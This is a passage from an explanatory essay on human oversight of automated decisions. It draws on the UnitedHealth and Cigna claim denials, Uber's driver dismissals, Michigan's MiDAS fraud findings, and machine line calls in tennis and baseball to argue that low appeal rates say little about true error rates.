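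No court has yet ruled on the central allegation. In February 2025 a judge let some of the claims proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested. By August the two sides were arguing about whether policyholders could recover part of what they had paid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the families could sue on behalf of other patients.

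Human reviewers may spend very little time on each decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payments in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer picked out claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. A refusal could leave the patient with the bill. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine care and did not prevent anyone from being treated, because it was applied only after treatment.

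In 2023, UnitedHealth and the other insurers that sell Medicare Advantage, private plans for Medicare patients, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. The health-policy organisation KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and that insurers at least partly overturned 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. These figures include decisions made by people as well as by software, so they do not measure how often AI was wrong.

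### Uber's two reviewers

Uber's software looks for signs of fraud by drivers. When four drivers challenged their dismissals in Amsterdam, the company said a specialised team had investigated each case, and that it closed an account only if two employees agreed. The district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

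In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The quotation comes from Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister on the drivers' side. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case, describes the finding in the same way. The dismissals therefore counted as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though two employees were involved.

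Requiring two people to agree protects drivers best when they judge independently. If each reviewer independently spotted half of the wrongful accusations, only a quarter would get past both. But if both rely only on the same fraud signal, the second reviewer adds nothing. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* concludes from the case that human intervention has to come from someone who can change the decision.

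Nobody has published how often Uber's fraud signals were wrong, and the court did not measure it. Its ruling mainly gave drivers a right to information about how the company had judged them. The drivers had gone to court in 2020 and waited about two and a half years for a ruling in their favour. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The penalties were for withholding information rather than for the drivers' lost earnings.

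### Line calls in tennis

In March 2006, men's professional tennis began letting players appeal to Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Officials still called each ball in or out, but Hawk-Eye's ruling on a challenge was final. A player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when Hawk-Eye upheld the official's call. Hawk-Eye's maker puts its average error at 3.6 millimetres, about a twentieth of the width of a ball.

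Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how officials behaved once a machine could publicly overrule them. They compared 109 matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded the bounces in both periods, so the researchers could also count the mistakes that nobody challenged.

Officials began calling more close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share they wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed just inside the line, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. This is probably because a wrong "out" call is more awkward to correct. After a wrong "in" call, play continues, and a successful challenge settles who won the point. But a wrong "out" call stops the rally, and the umpire has to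 decide whether to replay the point or award it, which may start another argument.

For all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the results were:

| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Out balls called in | In balls called out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before players could challenge | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With challenges, official's first call | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With challenges, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

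Knowing that a machine might correct them did not make officials careless. If anything, they made slightly fewer mistakes overall, though that difference could be due to chance after adjusting for the kind of ball and match. On very close serves, however, their error rate rose by about 7 percentage points. The tournaments differed before and after the change, and when Almog and colleagues compared only those observed in both periods, the shift towards calling balls "in" was smaller and might also be due to chance. But after a public correction, officials tended to avoid repeating the same kind of mistake for the rest of the match, which supports the idea that they were responding to the machine.

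Most of the men's tour has since replaced line judges with cameras that call every ball, and Wimbledon did the same in 2025. Players can no longer challenge a call, because the machine makes the original call. During a match there that year, an operator accidentally switched off part of the system, and it did not call a ball that landed out. The umpire could have called it out himself but ordered a replay. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, who would have won the game on that point, lost the game but won the match. The umpire had to take over without warning from a machine that almost never failed, a situation Bainbridge described in 1983.

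### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if he thinks it passed through the strike zone, and otherwise a ball. The batter, catcher or pitcher can immediately appeal to a camera system, whose ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

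Players won 5,686 of their 10,557 challenges, or 54%, in the first regular season, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The 54% measures how often umpires were wrong on the calls that players chose to dispute, not the umpires' overall error rate or the machine's error rate.

Umpires changed their calls too. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) compared pitches near the edge of the zone since 2015 against one fixed reference. Umpires miscalled 27% of the most common fastballs there between 2015 and 2025, but only 20% in 2026. They had already been improving, but this gain went beyond the earlier trend. Nearly all of it came from calling fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone. For changeups, a slower pitch, umpires also wrongly called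 more balls on pitches inside it. Like the tennis officials, they shifted towards one kind of mistake. The league also changed the official definition of the strike zone in 2026, so the threat of correction may not explain the whole shift.

### Why few appeals do not mean few mistakes

A low appeal rate is poor evidence that an organisation's decisions are sound. In Michigan, people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period (4,955 cases, compared with 62,784 that nobody appealed). When the agency reviewed the unappealed findings, it reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%.

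Even professional athletes, who can appeal in seconds and lose almost nothing by it, let most mistakes stand. In tennis, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. In baseball, when the umpire's call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged about 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding team 31% to 65%.

Some players don't realise that the call was wrong. Lee and colleagues found that challenges matched what players could see much more closely than they matched the exact position of the pitch. Others may be saving their challenges. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a pitch on which Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals was called out with two runners on base. Tracking data put the pitch outside the strike zone, and his team had both challenges left, but he didn't appeal and the inning ended. He may have agreed with the umpire, been unsure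 or thought a later call might matter more. A sick patient or an unemployed cook has further reasons to stay silent, including not knowing that she can appeal.

The success rate of appeals doesn't reveal the error rate either, because people mostly appeal when they think they can win. In the Medicare Advantage figures, appeals overturned nearly 10% of all refusals. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. Some refusals may also have been overturned because of new documents rather than because the old ones were misjudged.

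Finding the true error rate requires re-examining a random sample of the undisputed decisions. If Michigan had carefully reviewed 100 such findings soon after MiDAS started, and 70 were wrong, it could have concluded that the true share was probably between 61% and 79%. But reviewers who averaged wages over a quarter would have confirmed many of the mistakes. The reviewers have to use different evidence, and preferably should not have to defend the original decisions.

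### Why athletes accept the machine's ruling

| | Who could overturn the machine | How often it was wrong | Time until correction | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | A judge, if the person appealed | 85% of unappealed computer-only findings | Two to ten years | Claimants, then the state |
| UnitedHealth denials | The insurer or outside reviewers, if the patient appealed | Unknown | Lawsuit unresolved after three years | Patients, according to the lawsuit |
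| Uber dismissals | Two employees, before the dismissal | Unknown | About two and a half years in court | Drivers, then Uber |
| Tennis and baseball challenges | Nobody | Rarely by much (3.6 mm on average in tennis) | Seconds | The player or team |

The sports machines are the only ones here whose rulings nobody can overturn, yet they have caused the least trouble. One reason is that they measure something both sides agree should decide the matter. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes how the league worked towards that agreement over seven years of trials, refining the system and winning over players, managers, umpires and fans. The rulebook describes the strike zone as a three-dimensional space above home plate, while the machine uses a flat rectangle 17 inches wide, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. By contrast, no camera can measure whether a claimant meant to deceive the state,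 and people had not agreed that a quarterly average should decide it.

Correction in sport is also quick. A baseball team learns within seconds whether a call stands, and the game resumes from the right count. Tennis is a partial exception, because officials can't restart an interrupted rally from where it stopped. But someone who loses her income because of a fraud finding may miss the rent long before a judge reads her appeal, and a refund years later will not reverse an eviction.

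The stakes in sport are small. The Associated Press reported an estimate that the Cincinnati Reds gained more from challenges than any other team, at 16.8 runs over the season, or about a tenth of a run per game. A bad call can hurt either team, and neither team runs the cameras. In Michigan, the agency that chose the system also imposed the penalties, and an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient objects. The agency and the insurer each have less reason to look for mistakes in their own favour than for mistakes against them.

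Finally, in baseball the people affected can contest a call. A catcher sees the pitch from close up, knows the rules and needs only to tap his helmet. The drivers in Amsterdam needed a union and a data-rights organisation to bring their cases, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. Many of the people Michigan accused didn't receive proper notice that they had anything to contest.

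Sport has all these advantages at once, so we can't tell from it which of them matters most. The example of sport also doesn't mean that people want machines to decide everything. In a 2024 league survey, 47% of baseball fans preferred the challenge system, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the worker nearest to it may take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, because the blame falls on a human operator who had little control over it.

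One of Elish's examples is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which could have braked in time, were off because Uber's software was driving. But within days, the local police chief suggested that the car was probably not at fault and that its safety driver might face charges. Video showed the driver looking down before the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

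MiDAS does not fit this pattern. Public criticism focused on the computer and the agency's leaders rather than the investigators, who had handled thousands of wrong findings and were the obvious workers to blame. The state reassigned the head of the agency in January 2017 and later paid compensation.

Elish's account helps explain the difference, because she expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a dramatic, widely reported accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of those accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Michigan's mistakes also came to light slowly, and in most cases no employee had been close enough to the decision to be blamed.

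In Michigan, the harm fell on the claimants. The agency assumed the computer was reliable and treated about 40,000 people as cheats, who then had to prove they weren't. Elish's idea doesn't quite cover them because it concerns workers who operate a system. It is a much better fit for an employee who has to sign hundreds of verdicts a day.

### How human decisions compare

People make mistakes without machines too, so a high error rate doesn't by itself show that an organisation should have left the decisions to its staff. Tennis offers the clearest comparison, because officials working alone made 13.9 mistakes per 100 close calls, and 9.0 remained once players could appeal to a machine that had the final word.

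In Michigan, a rougher comparison favours people. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals against MiDAS, according to Open Minds. In the year to September 2016, most of it after staff had resumed deciding fraud cases, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions they considered. That figure covers appeals of every kind, some of which may have concerned older automated decisions. Still, the agency's ordinary decisions seem to have been upheld on appeal much more often than its automated fraud findings, though many of them were wrong too. In Australia, where officials still set disability budgets themselves, most of the decisions that people take to the tribunal also change.

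Human systems can also be very slow. In 2017, Americans who appealed to a judge for disability benefits waited an average of about 600 days for a decision. An automated system that settled the simple cases correctly could shorten the wait for everyone else.

Returning decisions to staff did not solve Michigan's fraud problem either. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic, and an audit in December 2023 found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. The surge in claims would have strained any system, but a computer can quickly check a claim against a register of deaths. If the state had used software for such checks and left people to judge intent, it might have stopped some of these payments without repeating the mistakes of MiDAS.

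There is no public comparison of decisions made with UnitedHealth's or Uber's software and those made by staff without it. Staff might wrongly refuse more patients and dismiss more honest drivers than the software does, or fewer. The companies hold records that would help show which, which is partly why the families and drivers have spent so much of their time in court asking for documents.
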